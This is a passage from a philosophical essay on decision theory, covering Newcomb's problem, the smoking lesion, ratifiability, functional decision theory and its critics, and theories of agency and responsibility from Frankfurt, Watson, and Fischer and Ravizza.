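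She might learn more about herself by observing her own deliberation. Huttegger describes Brian Skyrms's model of this process. Suppose she starts out undecided and thinks that taking one box makes the million much more probable. Taking one box then has the higher expected value, so she becomes more confident that she will do it. As her confidence grows, the act itself would give her less new evidence, and the gap shrinks between the probability of the million given that she takes one box and its probability given that she takes both. With the usual prizes, her options are worth the same when the gap is one tenth of a percentage point, because 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000.

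Skyrms showed that she can get stuck there. If she became any surer of taking one box, the gap would shrink further and taking both would look better, so she would move back. She ends up almost sure that she will take one box but never fully decides to. Someone who was initially almost certain that she would take both boxes would become fully certain of it. Causal decision theorists recommend taking both boxes however confident she is at first, so the two theories still disagree.

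Huttegger thinks the person in this model stops deliberating too soon, because two options can have the same expected value before she has learned everything she can about herself. In his own models, the gap keeps shrinking even when the options are tied. Taking both boxes then has the higher expected value, and she eventually becomes certain that she will take both.

This result assumes that reflection will remove the correlation, and Huttegger grants that it need not. It should for someone with what he calls *integrity*, whose choice depends only on her beliefs, her desires and a decision rule she accepts as correct. If she thinks the predictor knows more about how she chooses than she can find out by deliberating, her act may remain evidence about the box, and she may take only one box. The predictors in most versions of the story seem to have this advantage, whether they read brains or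 compare her with thousands of other people.

### Desires that Susan doesn't know about

Lewis accepted that the tickle defence works for a fully rational person, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also apply to people who are only partly rational. Something other than Susan's beliefs and desires might influence her choice, or she might not know how strong those beliefs and desires are until she acts. In either case, smoking could still be evidence about the lesion.

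Huttegger replies that every decision theory makes demands that real people can't meet. Causal decision theorists ask Susan to weigh every relevant hypothesis about what causes what, which may be harder than knowing what she wants. He says we should compare the theories at their best to find out which is the better guide. He also borrows a point from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who found it unclear how someone could act on beliefs she had no access to. That access doesn't have to be conscious, and she doesn't have to be able to put her beliefs into words.

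*Realistic Newcomb Problems* disputes that she needs such access. Under the evidential rule, she should choose the act with the highest expected value given her actual beliefs and desires. She can do this consistently without being able to report them or even having an opinion about them, just as people speak grammatically without knowing the rules. If so, ignorance of one's own desires is not a failure of rationality, and Susan could follow the evidential rule perfectly while smoking was still bad news for her.

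In an example from the same commentary, a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke so strong that people with the gene would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. People without it have at most a weak desire to smoke. You have only a weak desire and want much more to avoid cancer, but you don't know this about yourself, so you don't know whether you have the gene.

In this case the correlation arises even if everyone follows the evidential rule. People with the gene smoke because they value smoking more than their health. You abstain because everyone with the gene smokes, so abstaining gives you the excellent news that you don't have it. But you never had the gene, so you gave up a small pleasure for nothing. Causal decision theorists would tell you to smoke.

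Ahmed has two replies to such worries. The first is that you would discover your desire by deliberating, since you would notice yourself becoming confident that you were going to smoke. But if you are certain that you will smoke, you have already decided, so the discovery comes too late to help, and if you are only fairly confident, smoking is still bad news.

Ahmed's other reply doesn't require you to know all your desires. Suppose you know that smoking would be worse news than abstaining, and that if you abstain, it will be for this reason. By abstaining, you would then learn only that you avoid bad news, which has nothing to do with the gene, so smoking isn't worse news after all. This reply would rule out many smoking cases, but not the one with the overwhelming desire, because there you don't know how much you want to smoke and so don't know whether smoking would be worse news by your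 own standards. People do sometimes act on desires they haven't recognised, and even if Ahmed called the case unrealistic, it would only need to be coherent to show that the evidential rule can go wrong.

### Choosing for the person who has chosen

Eells kept Jeffrey's rule and added self-knowledge, but Jeffrey himself changed the rule. Skyrms (1990) explains in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* that Newcomb's problem had convinced Jeffrey that the act with the best evidential value isn't always the one to choose. Jeffrey's new advice was to choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen.

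More exactly, an act is *ratifiable* if, on the supposition that you have finally decided on it, no other act has a higher expected value. To test an act A, you compare it with each alternative B:

- value of A, given a decision to do A ≥ value of B, given a decision to do A

The encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl* describes a two-stage rule. You first eliminate the acts that fail this test, then choose the remaining act with the highest expected value.

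Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem forecasts decisions with 90% accuracy and that, given your decision, what your hand does is no further evidence about what is in the box.

| Decision you suppose you have made | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|
| to take one box | 900,000 | 901,000 |
| to take both | 100,000 | 101,000 |

If you have decided to take one box, you would do better to take both, so taking one box isn't ratifiable, but taking both boxes is. Jeffrey gets the two-boxer's answer without mentioning causes.

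To fill in this table, you have to separate the decision from the act. The figure of 901,000 is the value of taking both boxes after deciding to take one, which would make no sense if deciding and doing were the same thing. There has to be some chance that you won't do what you have decided. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, points out that Jeffrey avoids causal notions only by introducing decisions that are distinct from acts and prior to them.

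Jeffrey soon gave up the rule because of a case from Bas van Fraassen about two prisoners. Each gets four years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets ten years. Each expects the other to decide as he does. Jeffrey thought confessing was the right choice, since it shortens a prisoner's sentence whatever the other man does. Van Fraassen added that anything that made one prisoner fail to carry out his decision would probably make the other fail too.

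Now suppose you have decided to confess. If you do confess, the other prisoner probably will too, and you will get four years. If you slip and stay silent, he has probably slipped too, and you will get one year. By Jeffrey's test, confessing is no longer ratifiable, while staying silent is. Knowing your decision doesn't screen off your act from his, because your slip is evidence that he slipped too.

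Such slips also threaten Eells's defence, because someone can know all her beliefs and desires without knowing whether her hand will move as she intends. Eells and Sober (1986), in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, defend the evidential theory by making assumptions about rational deliberation. One is that a person should regard the direction of any slip as random with respect to the outcome. If she thought her act would match the outcome however she deliberated, there would be no point in applying decision theory.

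Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, accepts this for the extreme case but says that the problem also arises in much less extreme ones. The prisoners' slips may be correlated even if each man usually does what he decides. The prisoners would then still have good reason to deliberate, and the evidential rule could still mislead them. Sobel finds van Fraassen's story possible but implausible. A stroke or a dose of truth serum might come between a prisoner's decision and his act, but it is hard to see why this would happen to both men.

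Sobel prefers a case about popcorn. You are in a cinema and would love some popcorn, but you are nearly sure the vendor has sold out, and going to the lobby for nothing would be very annoying. You also believe that whenever there is popcorn, the word POPCORN flashes on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice. You are suggestible, and nearly sure that you will go only if the signal influences you. Going would therefore be strong evidence that there is popcorn.

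Sobel says you should obviously stay in your seat, since you think the popcorn is gone. But the evidential formula favours going. If you recalculate as you deliberate, you become more confident that you will go, and therefore that there is popcorn, so going looks better still. Jeffrey's test doesn't help either. If you decided to stay but went anyway, the signal would probably be the reason, so going would have the higher value and staying isn't ratifiable.

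An evidential theorist can reply that someone who goes because of a calculation knows why she is going, so she knows that her going is not a sign of a hidden signal. Sobel also suggests a version in which a manager predicts what customers will do and stocks popcorn to match. This version avoids the reply, but it is so similar to Newcomb's problem that a committed one-boxer may see nothing absurd in going.

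### What goes on the list

Van Fraassen also suggested a version of Susan's case in which the lesion affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Ahmed answers that Susan is then choosing between *trying* to smoke and not smoking. Trying is no evidence of the lesion, so she should try. *Realistic Newcomb Problems* accepts this, and the advice seems right. But the advice changes because Ahmed has replaced the option of smoking with that of trying to smoke, and the natural reason for doing so is that Susan doesn't control whether her attempt succeeds.

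The list of options must also exclude "take both boxes and find a million". If that were an option, it would be the right choice under the evidential rule, because it would be the best news of all. Lewis defined a person's options as the most specific propositions that she can make true "at will". Schwarz, in *What are our options?*, objects that someone who can raise his hand at will can also make it true that he raises his hand and Caesar crossed the Rubicon. Similarly, if the opaque box is full, you can make it true that you take both boxes and find a million.

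We could exclude such propositions by saying that the part about Caesar or the million isn't up to you, but that brings back the boundary between what you control and what you don't. Evidential theorists might instead adopt Hedden's test for options, which excludes the million without mentioning causes. But they would then have to count what the decision-maker's hand does after the decision as news, not as something she chooses.

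The evidential rule also brings back a boundary, between what the agent knows about her own mind and what she does not. Suppose two sisters, Ann and Beth, both have the lesion and the same craving for cigarettes. Ann recognises the craving, while Beth thinks she is restless from too much coffee. Ann already has the bad news, so by the evidential rule she should smoke. For Beth, smoking would still be bad news, so she should abstain. If someone pointed out the craving to Beth, she should smoke too, although the lesion would affect her just as it did before.

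## The view that one controls one's disposition or algorithm

Anyone who wants to take one box and also tell Susan to smoke must count the prediction as within the agent's control and the lesion as outside it. Several writers have tried to justify this distinction by arguing that control begins with whatever produces the act, which may be a disposition, a decision rule or an algorithm, rather than with the act itself.

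### A ride out of the desert

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, you are stranded in the desert, and a driver offers to take you to the city if you agree to pay her $1,000 on arrival. She can't make you pay, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Being left behind would cost you the equivalent of $1,000,000. Once you are in the city, paying gains you nothing and isn't evidence of anything good, so causal and evidential decision theorists would both keep the money. If you know that you would do the same, you can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will almost certainly leave you in the desert.

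David Gauthier's solution in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) was to assess dispositions before acts. Suppose that help with the harvest is worth 10 to Hume's farmer and that he would lose 4 by returning it. Once his neighbour has helped, the farmer does best by staying at home and keeping the full 10. But a neighbour who can tell that he would stay at home won't help him. A farmer whose neighbours know he is disposed to return help gains 6 each year. One without this disposition gains 10 only when he fools them, so he does worse on average if they see through him more than 40% of the time.

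For Gauthier, a disposition is rational if no other would serve the person better, and an act is rational if it expresses a rational disposition. So the farmer should return the help, and you should pay the driver. The same test supports both taking one box and smoking. If the predictor can detect dispositions, a disposition to take one box gets you the million, but a disposition to abstain from smoking doesn't affect whether Susan has the lesion.

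In *Good and Real* (2006), the computer scientist Gary Drescher asks how choices can make sense for a mind that is a machine in a deterministic world. He argues that an act can be a means to something it doesn't cause, as long as that thing would be true if you acted that way. His test case is a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The first holds $1,000, and the second holds $1 million if and only if the predictor forecast that you would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. Drescher would leave the $1,000 even after seeing the million in the second box.

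MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) explain in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that the forecast has to be about what you would do if you saw a full box. If it were about what you will actually do, you could make every forecast wrong by resolving to take one box only if the million is missing.

Evidential decision theorists take both transparent boxes, because their choice gives them no evidence about money they can already see. Drescher's reason for leaving the $1,000 is therefore not evidential. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that his case has the same structure as the ride from the desert, since in each you get something worth a million dollars only if someone predicts that you will later give up $1,000. Yet some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes, perhaps because it seems wrong to cheat a person who saved your life.

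### Action, innards or output

In her 2009 post *Decision theory*, Anna Salamon asks which part of itself an agent should imagine being different when it compares its options. She uses Pearl's method of intervening on one variable, or node, of a causal graph. She describes three candidates for that node and uses Newcomb's problem and a prisoner's dilemma to distinguish them.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the dilemma, you and a psychological twin, in separate rooms, each choose to cooperate or defect. You each get $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one of you defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

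| Node you set | What stays fixed | Newcomb's problem | Prisoner's dilemma with a similar agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| your action | whatever the action doesn't cause, including the prediction | both boxes | defect |
| your physical "innards" | whatever the innards don't physically affect | one box | cooperate only if your innards physically affect the other's choice |
| the output of your algorithm | whatever doesn't depend on that output | one box | cooperate if the other probably runs the same algorithm |

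Salamon uses "innards" to mean the physical circuitry between what you sense and what you do. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor scanned this circuitry, so if you suppose that it is the kind that one-boxes, you should also suppose that the box is full. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, your twin's circuitry resembles yours, but yours has no effect on hers. If you change only your own, she still does whatever she was going to do, and you gain $1,000 by defecting.

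An algorithm is a procedure that turns inputs into an output, and two brains can run the same one. If you suppose that it returns "cooperate", you should suppose that it does so in both.

If Susan controls her own circuitry, whether she should smoke depends on where her lesion is. If the lesion is outside the circuitry and influences it, changing the circuitry would not change the lesion, so she should smoke. But if the lesion is part of the circuitry, supposing that the circuitry were different could mean supposing that she has no lesion, in which case she should abstain.

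### Functional decision theory

The idea that a decision-maker sets the output of her algorithm came from Yudkowsky, and he and Soares developed it into functional decision theory. They treat a decision-maker as carrying out a mathematical function that takes beliefs, aims and observations and returns an act. The function must return the same act in her head as in an accurate model of her, just as 6288 + 1048 must come to 7336 on every working calculator.

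Yudkowsky and Soares say that two systems that compute the same function both *subjunctively depend* on it. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case, as when a scribe writes down what a calculator displays. Correlation alone is not enough for subjunctive dependence. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris instead would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

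To evaluate an act, you suppose that your own decision function returns it, and let everything that depends on that output change to match:

- value of act a = expected utility given do(output of my decision function on these inputs = a)

Their graph of Newcomb's problem has two branches:

- output → act → money
- output → prediction → contents of the opaque box → money

With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the output "one box" is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000, while "both boxes" is worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000, so you should take one box. The graph resembles Spohn's, with an output in place of his decision. Spohn's decision has to come before the prediction, but a function's output doesn't occur at any particular time, so the same reasoning applies even if you first hear of the boxes after the predictor has left.

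But if your function returns "one box" on these inputs, it does so necessarily, so supposing that it returns "both boxes" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 does not equal 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of such suppositions, and they consider this their theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) defend the same theory and add a case in which they think the best act is one that causal dominance rules out.

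### What the lesion changes

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the smoking lesion, the lesion makes people who have it love smoking and gives 99% of them fatal cancer. Only 1% of other people get the cancer. Avoiding cancer is worth 1,000,000. Smoking is worth 1,000 to someone with the lesion and −1 to someone without it, and Susan can't tell which of these preferences is hers.

Her preferences are among the inputs to her decision function. The graph therefore needs two outputs, one for a Susan who likes smoking and one for a Susan who doesn't, and the lesion determines which of them takes effect:

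- output for someone who likes smoking → act
- output for someone who doesn't → act
- lesion → act, by selecting between the two outputs
- lesion → cancer

Suppose that Susan does have the lesion, though for all she knows the chance is one half. The output she settles is the one for someone who likes smoking. No arrow leads from that output to the lesion, so the lesion is equally probable whatever the output is. If the other output is "abstain", the values are:

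- "smoke": 0.5 × (10,000 + 1,000) + 0.5 × 990,000 = 500,500
- "abstain": 0.5 × 10,000 + 0.5 × 990,000 = 500,000

She should smoke. She expects to gain 500 rather than 1,000 because there is an even chance that she lacks the lesion, in which case the other output determines what she does.

On this view, Susan controls what she concludes from her desires, but not the desires themselves. The lesion acts through her desires, which her reasoning takes as given, while the predictor copies the result of her reasoning. Functional decision theorists therefore have a reason to treat the two problems differently that doesn't depend on which answers they want, although a lesion that acted on the decision rule itself would be harder for them to place on either side of this boundary.

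Yudkowsky and Soares, however, recommend that philosophers abandon the smoking lesion problem, and they offer other cases in its place. They agree with Eells that it is contrived to make someone choose without knowing her own desires. They add that if everyone followed the evidential rule, nobody would smoke and the correlation would disappear. The earlier case of the overwhelming desire to smoke is an exception.

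One of these is about a house that may have termites, which would cost its owner $1,000,000. A predictor who never errs finds out whether it has them. She then sends the owner a letter asking for $1,000, but only if either there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner won't. The letter explains all this.

Someone who conditions on her act will pay, because among people who get the letter, those who pay have houses without termites. She would pay even if she knew her own mind perfectly, so the tickle defence doesn't help. Causal and functional decision theorists both refuse, because neither paying nor being disposed to pay affects whether the house has termites.

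### Setting the decision or the rule

MacDermott and colleagues reduce the three theories to three formulas. D is the decision, U is utility, and R is the *decision rule*, which is whatever in the agent turns beliefs, desires and observations into a choice. E stands for expected value:

- evidential: E[U | D = d, observations]
- causal: E[U | do(D = d), observations]
- functional: E[U | do(R = r)]

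In Newcomb's problem, the rule influences both the decision and the prediction, which together determine the payoff. Conditioning on the decision gives evidence about the rule and therefore about the prediction, which favours taking one box. Intervening on the decision leaves the prediction unchanged, which favours taking both. Intervening on the rule changes both the decision and the prediction, so with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the expected payoff is again 990,000 for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both.

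The functional formula leaves out observations, which matters when the boxes are transparent. If someone sees the million and takes it into account, taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000. If they instead evaluate whole rules in advance, the rule "take one box if the million is there, and otherwise both" is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010, while always taking both is worth $11,000.

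The formula also doesn't specify what it means to set a rule. Suppose you and your twin run the same source code. If setting your rule changes only the program in your own head, your twin's rule stays the same and you should defect, as with Salamon's innards. But if it changes what the code does wherever it runs, you should cooperate. MacDermott and colleagues call the second kind of change logical and say that functional decision theory requires it.

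In principle, a researcher could discover the effects of an ordinary intervention by assigning acts at random to people like you and recording what happens, as long as the predictor can't foresee the assignments. But no experiment can make a piece of code give a different output everywhere. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet say how functional decision theorists would learn what their formula requires them to know. Conditioning on the rule instead of intervening on it would avoid this difficulty and give the same answers about the boxes and the twin, though perhaps not about the smoking lesion.

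### Rich one-boxers and healthy non-smokers

On the figures used earlier, one-boxers do better than two-boxers by 799,000 on average, but non-smokers do better than smokers by the same amount. If one-boxers' wealth is a reason to take one box, non-smokers' health seems an equally good reason not to smoke.

Functional decision theorists can answer by comparing how the same people would fare under each rule. If a thousand people in Susan's position all abstain, half of them still have the lesion, so they average −500,000. If they all smoke, they average −499,000. Non-smokers are healthier only because people with the lesion are more likely to smoke, and adopting a different rule wouldn't cure anyone. But if the predictor is still right 90% of the time, a thousand people average $900,000 if they all take one box and $101,000 if they all take both.

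This answer assumes that the predictor would still be right. In the case built to match the smoking lesion, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty exactly when it finds a brain state that half of all people have. If everyone took one box and their brain states stayed the same, half would get nothing, and the average payout would be $500,000, compared with $501,000 if everyone took both. One-boxers are rich in that case because they tend to lack the brain state, just as non-smokers are healthy because they tend to lack the lesion. So the argument from riches supports taking one box only if the predictions would change along with people's rules, as they would if the predictor modelled each person's reasoning.

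Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes put the argument in a way that loses this advantage. They say that everyone should be glad if a beloved daughter follows functional decision theory, because its followers get more of what they want. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill replies that whether to be glad depends on the world she lives in. If she might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope that she follows the evidential theory. Her following it would be good news about her genes, but functional decision theorists tell Susan to ignore that kind of news.

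### When it pays to be irrational

Two-boxers can agree that people disposed to take one box get richer. In 1978 Gibbard and Harper concluded that irrational people will do well if someone is good at predicting irrational choices and rewards them well. Lewis similarly answered in "Why Ain'cha Rich?" (1981) that the two-boxer never turned down a million, because there was no million for her to take when she chose.

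Parfit supported the distinction between disposition and act with a story in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him thoroughly irrational for a while, so threats no longer influence him and the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. It was rational for the man to take the drug, but what he does under its influence is still irrational. If Parfit is right, Gauthier can't infer that an act is rational from the fact that it expresses a disposition worth having.

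Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a causal decision theorist would sign a binding agreement to take one box if she could do so before the predictor examined her, since signing would cause the predictor to fill that box. But she would refuse to sign an agreement not to smoke, because it wouldn't reduce her chance of cancer. So the two problems differ even by her own standards. And if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, they argue, it should be rational to act as though you were already bound.

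Schwarz has found that many students who favour taking one box reason in much this way. He agrees that anyone who can bind herself before the prediction should do so. But binding turns her later self into an automaton that carries out the plan, with no decision left to make. Someone who never bound herself still has to decide when she faces the boxes, and she can't choose then to have been bound all along.

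MacAskill would rate acts and dispositions separately, each by its expected effects. On this view, it is best in the desert to be the kind of person who will pay, even though the best act once in the city is to keep the money. He compares this with chess, where checkmate decides who wins, but a player does better by following rules of thumb such as not bringing the queen out early.

Once the hitchhiker is in the city with her wallet, the deliberative "should" is about her act, so MacAskill's two ratings give her only one piece of advice, which is to keep the money. Functional decision theorists disagree because they think her present reasoning also determines what the driver foresaw. Both sides agree about what made the driver stop, but they disagree about whether she still controls it.

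Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that the predictor rewards irrationality. They argue that a predictor that paid people for always choosing the alphabetically first option would be unfair, because it would reward how they choose rather than what they choose. Newcomb's predictor pays anyone it expects to take one box, whatever the person's reasons, so Yudkowsky and Soares consider the problem fair. They think functional decision theory does at least as well as its rivals in all fair problems, though they can't yet define fairness exactly.

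Schwarz replies in *On Functional Decision Theory* that causal decision theorists have their own idea of fairness. They will say that the problem isn't fair because the payoff depends partly on what is already in the box, which the agent doesn't control. We would already have to know where control begins to decide who is right about fairness.

### A bomb, a blackmailer and a father

MacAskill thinks that when people know exactly what each option will bring, they should take the best one. He argues that functional decision theorists must reject this. In his example, you must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, long dead, put the bomb in the left box if and only if she predicted that you would take the right one. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note saying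 she expected you to take the right box. Under functional decision theory, you should take the left box, because if your algorithm returned "left", there would almost certainly be no bomb.

Abram Demski, who has worked on related theories, defends this verdict in a comment on MacAskill's essay. He argues that someone who plans to go left will save $100 in all but one case in a trillion trillion, so complaining about the bomb is like complaining about a good bet after losing it. This is a convincing defence of the plan. But a gambler who has lost usually has no choice left, whereas you can still avoid the bomb by paying $100.

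Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, makes a similar objection using an example in which the way out costs less. Suppose a blackmailer knows a secret that would ruin you, and you can keep it safe by paying him $1, once. He is extremely good at predicting who will pay. Functional decision theorists would refuse, since people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, because once you are being blackmailed, you can't choose not to be.

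A reader objected that they would pay if the blackmailer made enough mistakes. If ruin costs 1,000,000 and he wrongly targets a fraction e of the people who would refuse, refusing costs e × 1,000,000 on average and paying costs 1. The reader should refuse only if e is less than one in a million. Schwarz accepts the point, but his own objection requires only one blackmailer that reliable.

He also doubts that success shows what is rational. To build an agent that does well in a world like ours, he would use causal decision theory and change what the agent wants. An agent who cares about her twin as much as about herself will cooperate, and one who is proud enough will defy blackmailers.

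In another of Schwarz's cases, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory had recommended having no children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So according to functional decision theory he should have children, and he ends up worse off than a causal decision theorist would.

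Some readers replied that the two men's situations can't be the same, or that a causal decision theorist in the son's place would face different payoffs because his existence isn't at stake. Schwarz answers that the son only needs reason to believe that his father faced the same choice. Under the functional rule, the son would choose partly for the sake of his own birth, even though nothing he does now could prevent it. The case shows how much can count as under a person's control on that rule.

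Schwarz wonders why the theory needs impossible suppositions. In ordinary mathematical reasoning, anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If your function in fact returns "one box", supposing that it returns "both boxes" would let you prove both that the opaque box is empty and that it is full. Someone could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box, which is closer to Gauthier's view and involves no false mathematics.

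Yudkowsky and Soares point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. But the mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true. A functional decision theorist may be almost certain that she will take one box, and she still has to suppose that she takes both and say what would be in the opaque box.

### Which processes run your algorithm

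MacAskill imagines a predictor much like the one in Neal's example of engineers and philosophers. Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and the predictor looks only at nationality. Its forecast doesn't seem to depend on your algorithm, so functional decision theorists should take both boxes. He thinks most ways of predicting people are like this, and that a theory meant to justify taking one box would therefore rarely justify it.

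They can accept this, as Demski suggests, and give the same advice as Neal. Demski adds that even nationality might be partly connected to your reasoning. If one Scot in ten heard a certain fairy tale as a child, and it influenced how those Scots think about the boxes, supposing that you choose differently might mean supposing that they do too. That might still change too few choices to alter the forecast.

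MacAskill next objects that there is no sharp line between a lesion and a predictor. Suppose that a physical process makes people inclined to take one box and also, by a separate route, puts money in it. Functional decision theorists would take both boxes. But if someone studies the process, works out what each person will do and puts the money there herself, functional decision theorists would take only one. We can imagine a series of cases between these two, in which she understands less and less of what she is doing. Functional decision theory's advice must switch somewhere in the series, and it seems implausible that a tiny physical change could make the difference.

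Demski replies that every theory based on expected value has such switches, since a tiny change in probability can make another act best. But when a probability changes gradually, the two acts are worth almost the same at the point where the recommended act changes. Functional decision theorists could give a similar answer by treating it as uncertain whether the forecast depends on their algorithm. They should then take one box if the chance that it does is above the earlier threshold of 1 in 800, at which the options are worth the same. But we could know every physical detail of the cases in MacAskill's series. The uncertainty would then be about what counts as running an algorithm, which the theory was supposed to specify.

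MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about whether two systems run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means the same thing there as here, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each sum, but if people there use it to mark positive numbers, it runs the same algorithm as ours. Nothing inside the two calculators determines which description is right. He concludes that whether a predictor runs your algorithm is equally arbitrary, and that what you should do is therefore arbitrary too.

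The calculator example alone may not weaken the view much. Under either description, both displays depend on the same sum, so both would change if the sum were different. Similarly, a predictor that writes "both" whenever it means "one" could still fill the box to match your reasoning. MacAskill's more serious worry is that, with enough freedom in interpreting physical states, almost anything could count as running your algorithm. If part of the American economy happened to match it, supposing that you chose differently would mean supposing that the economy was different too.

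Demski thinks that we already need facts about which computations are running, for example to say which creatures can suffer. He thinks a good account of computation would rule out such accidental matches. He also suggests that these suppositions might be partly subjective, as many theorists take probabilities to be. But if they are, two people could agree on every physical fact about a predictor and still disagree about whether its forecast is up to the person choosing.

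## The view that the boundary of the agent is not sharp

People can disagree about what is up to someone even when there is no predictor. Suppose a smoker's craving comes from a lesion in her brain. The lesion is in her head, as is everything she thinks with, so it is hard to say whether the craving is part of her or something she has to put up with. Philosophers of free will have long argued about such cases, mostly to find out when people are morally responsible for what they do. If they had an exact answer, it might show where control begins.

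### Three addicts

*Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971) starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. A *first-order* desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A *second-order* desire is a desire to have or not to have a first-order desire. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for their drug to understand them, without wanting to take it. But usually someone with a second-order desire wants a particular desire to be the one she acts on. Frankfurt calls this a *second-order volition*.

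He imagines three addicts, all with the same irresistible craving:

- The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win. When he gives in, he can say that a force other than his own moved him.
- The wanton addict may have the same two desires, but he doesn't care which of them wins. He may think hard about how to get the drug, but never about whether he wants to be moved by the craving.
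- The willing addict is delighted with his addiction. If the craving faded, he would try to revive it.

In Frankfurt's view, the willing addict has made the craving his own by endorsing it, so he may be responsible for taking the drug even though he couldn't have resisted. It doesn't matter whether the endorsement itself has causes.

We can apply this to Susan if we suppose that she has the lesion and feels the craving but can still resist it. The craving is her own if she is glad to be a smoker, and an outside force if she wishes she didn't have it. The boundary therefore separates some of her desires from others, rather than falling at one point in the chain from makeup to act. It could move if she changed her mind about the craving, even though the lesion would stay the same.

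That makes endorsement a poor guide to what she should do. If Susan came to hate her craving, she would be no less likely to get cancer. Similarly, someone may be proud to be the kind of person who takes one box, and the predictor may have noticed that about him. The trait is his own in Frankfurt's sense, but it doesn't follow that he can still change it, or that the contents of the box are up to him. Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, explains that neither addict controls what he does, and that they differ only in whether taking the drug expresses who he is. If "should" implies "can", then to say what someone should do, we need to know what he controls as well as what expresses him.

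### Wanting to want to want

Endorsement also leads to a regress. If Susan's craving is hers because she endorses it, we can ask what makes the endorsement hers. If it is hers because she endorses it too, we can ask the same about that third-order desire, and so on. Frankfurt admits that nothing in theory limits the number of levels, but he answers that a decisive commitment settles all of them at once. For example, someone who wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work can say that no question about higher-order desires arises.

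In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson calls this arbitrary. He argues that second-order volitions are just more desires, so adding them to a conflict only increases the number of contenders. Someone could be as indifferent to which of her second-order desires wins as the wanton addict is to his first-order ones. If a decisive commitment is what matters, the hierarchy of desires is unnecessary, because people can commit themselves directly to a course of action.

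Watson instead distinguishes what people desire from what they value. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet without seeing anything good in doing so. For Watson, a person's values are roughly the aims and principles she would defend in a calm moment when she isn't deceiving herself. She can use some of them to reject others, but she can't reject them all at once, because she would have nothing left to judge by. This is a better reason than Frankfurt's to stop the regress.

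It doesn't give a sharp boundary, though. Watson points out that we value some activities only because we have an appetite for them. One of his examples is smoking after a good meal, which makes no sense to anyone who has never craved tobacco. Susan may sincerely judge that a cigarette is one of life's pleasures, but only because the lesion made her crave cigarettes. Watson also notes that some desires affect people's judgement only while they last, which makes it hard to say what those people really value.

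*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) divides the replies to the regress into "structural" ones, such as Frankfurt's, which concern how someone's desires fit together, and "procedural" ones, which concern how she came to have them. A theory that takes this history into account can treat Susan differently if the lesion produced both her craving and her gladness about it.

### A process that responds to reasons

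John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza include history in their theory of *guidance control*, set out in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They hold that a person has guidance control over an act if the process, or "mechanism", that actually produced it responds to reasons and is her own.

To test the first condition, we keep the process the same and imagine giving her good reasons to act differently. She has to recognise such reasons fairly reliably, but she need only act on some of them. *Replies* (Fischer and Ravizza, 2000) discusses a case from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Fred is so afraid of leaving his house that he hasn't gone out in ten years and misses his daughter's wedding, though he would run outside if the house were on fire. Fischer and Ravizza say that he is responsible for staying in, because a process that can respond to one reason can respond to others, but they wouldn't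 blame him for it. They say that someone with a truly irresistible urge isn't responsible, and compare her to a sailor whose rudder has broken.

Fischer and Ravizza say a process becomes someone's own when she takes responsibility for it, which involves seeing herself as the source of what it leads her to do. Suppose a surgeon secretly operates on Mary, who has always supported abortion rights, and makes her firmly oppose abortion, with a full set of second-order desires that endorse her opposition. Mary's new views respond to reasons, and on Frankfurt's account they are hers. But on Fischer and Ravizza's account, she isn't responsible for acting on them until she has taken responsibility for the process the surgeon put there.

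Susan seems to pass the test of responding to reasons. She would presumably put her cigarette out if she smelled gas, and in the version with numbers, one in ten people with the lesion abstains even without such a reason. Whether the process is hers may depend on her history. If she has had the lesion since birth and has long regarded smoking as her own choice, she resembles Fred. If the lesion appeared last month and turned her from a contented non-smoker into a smoker, she is closer to Mary. She doesn't need to know about the lesion in either case, since Fischer and Ravizza don't require people to know everything about where their motives come from.

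### Where one process ends

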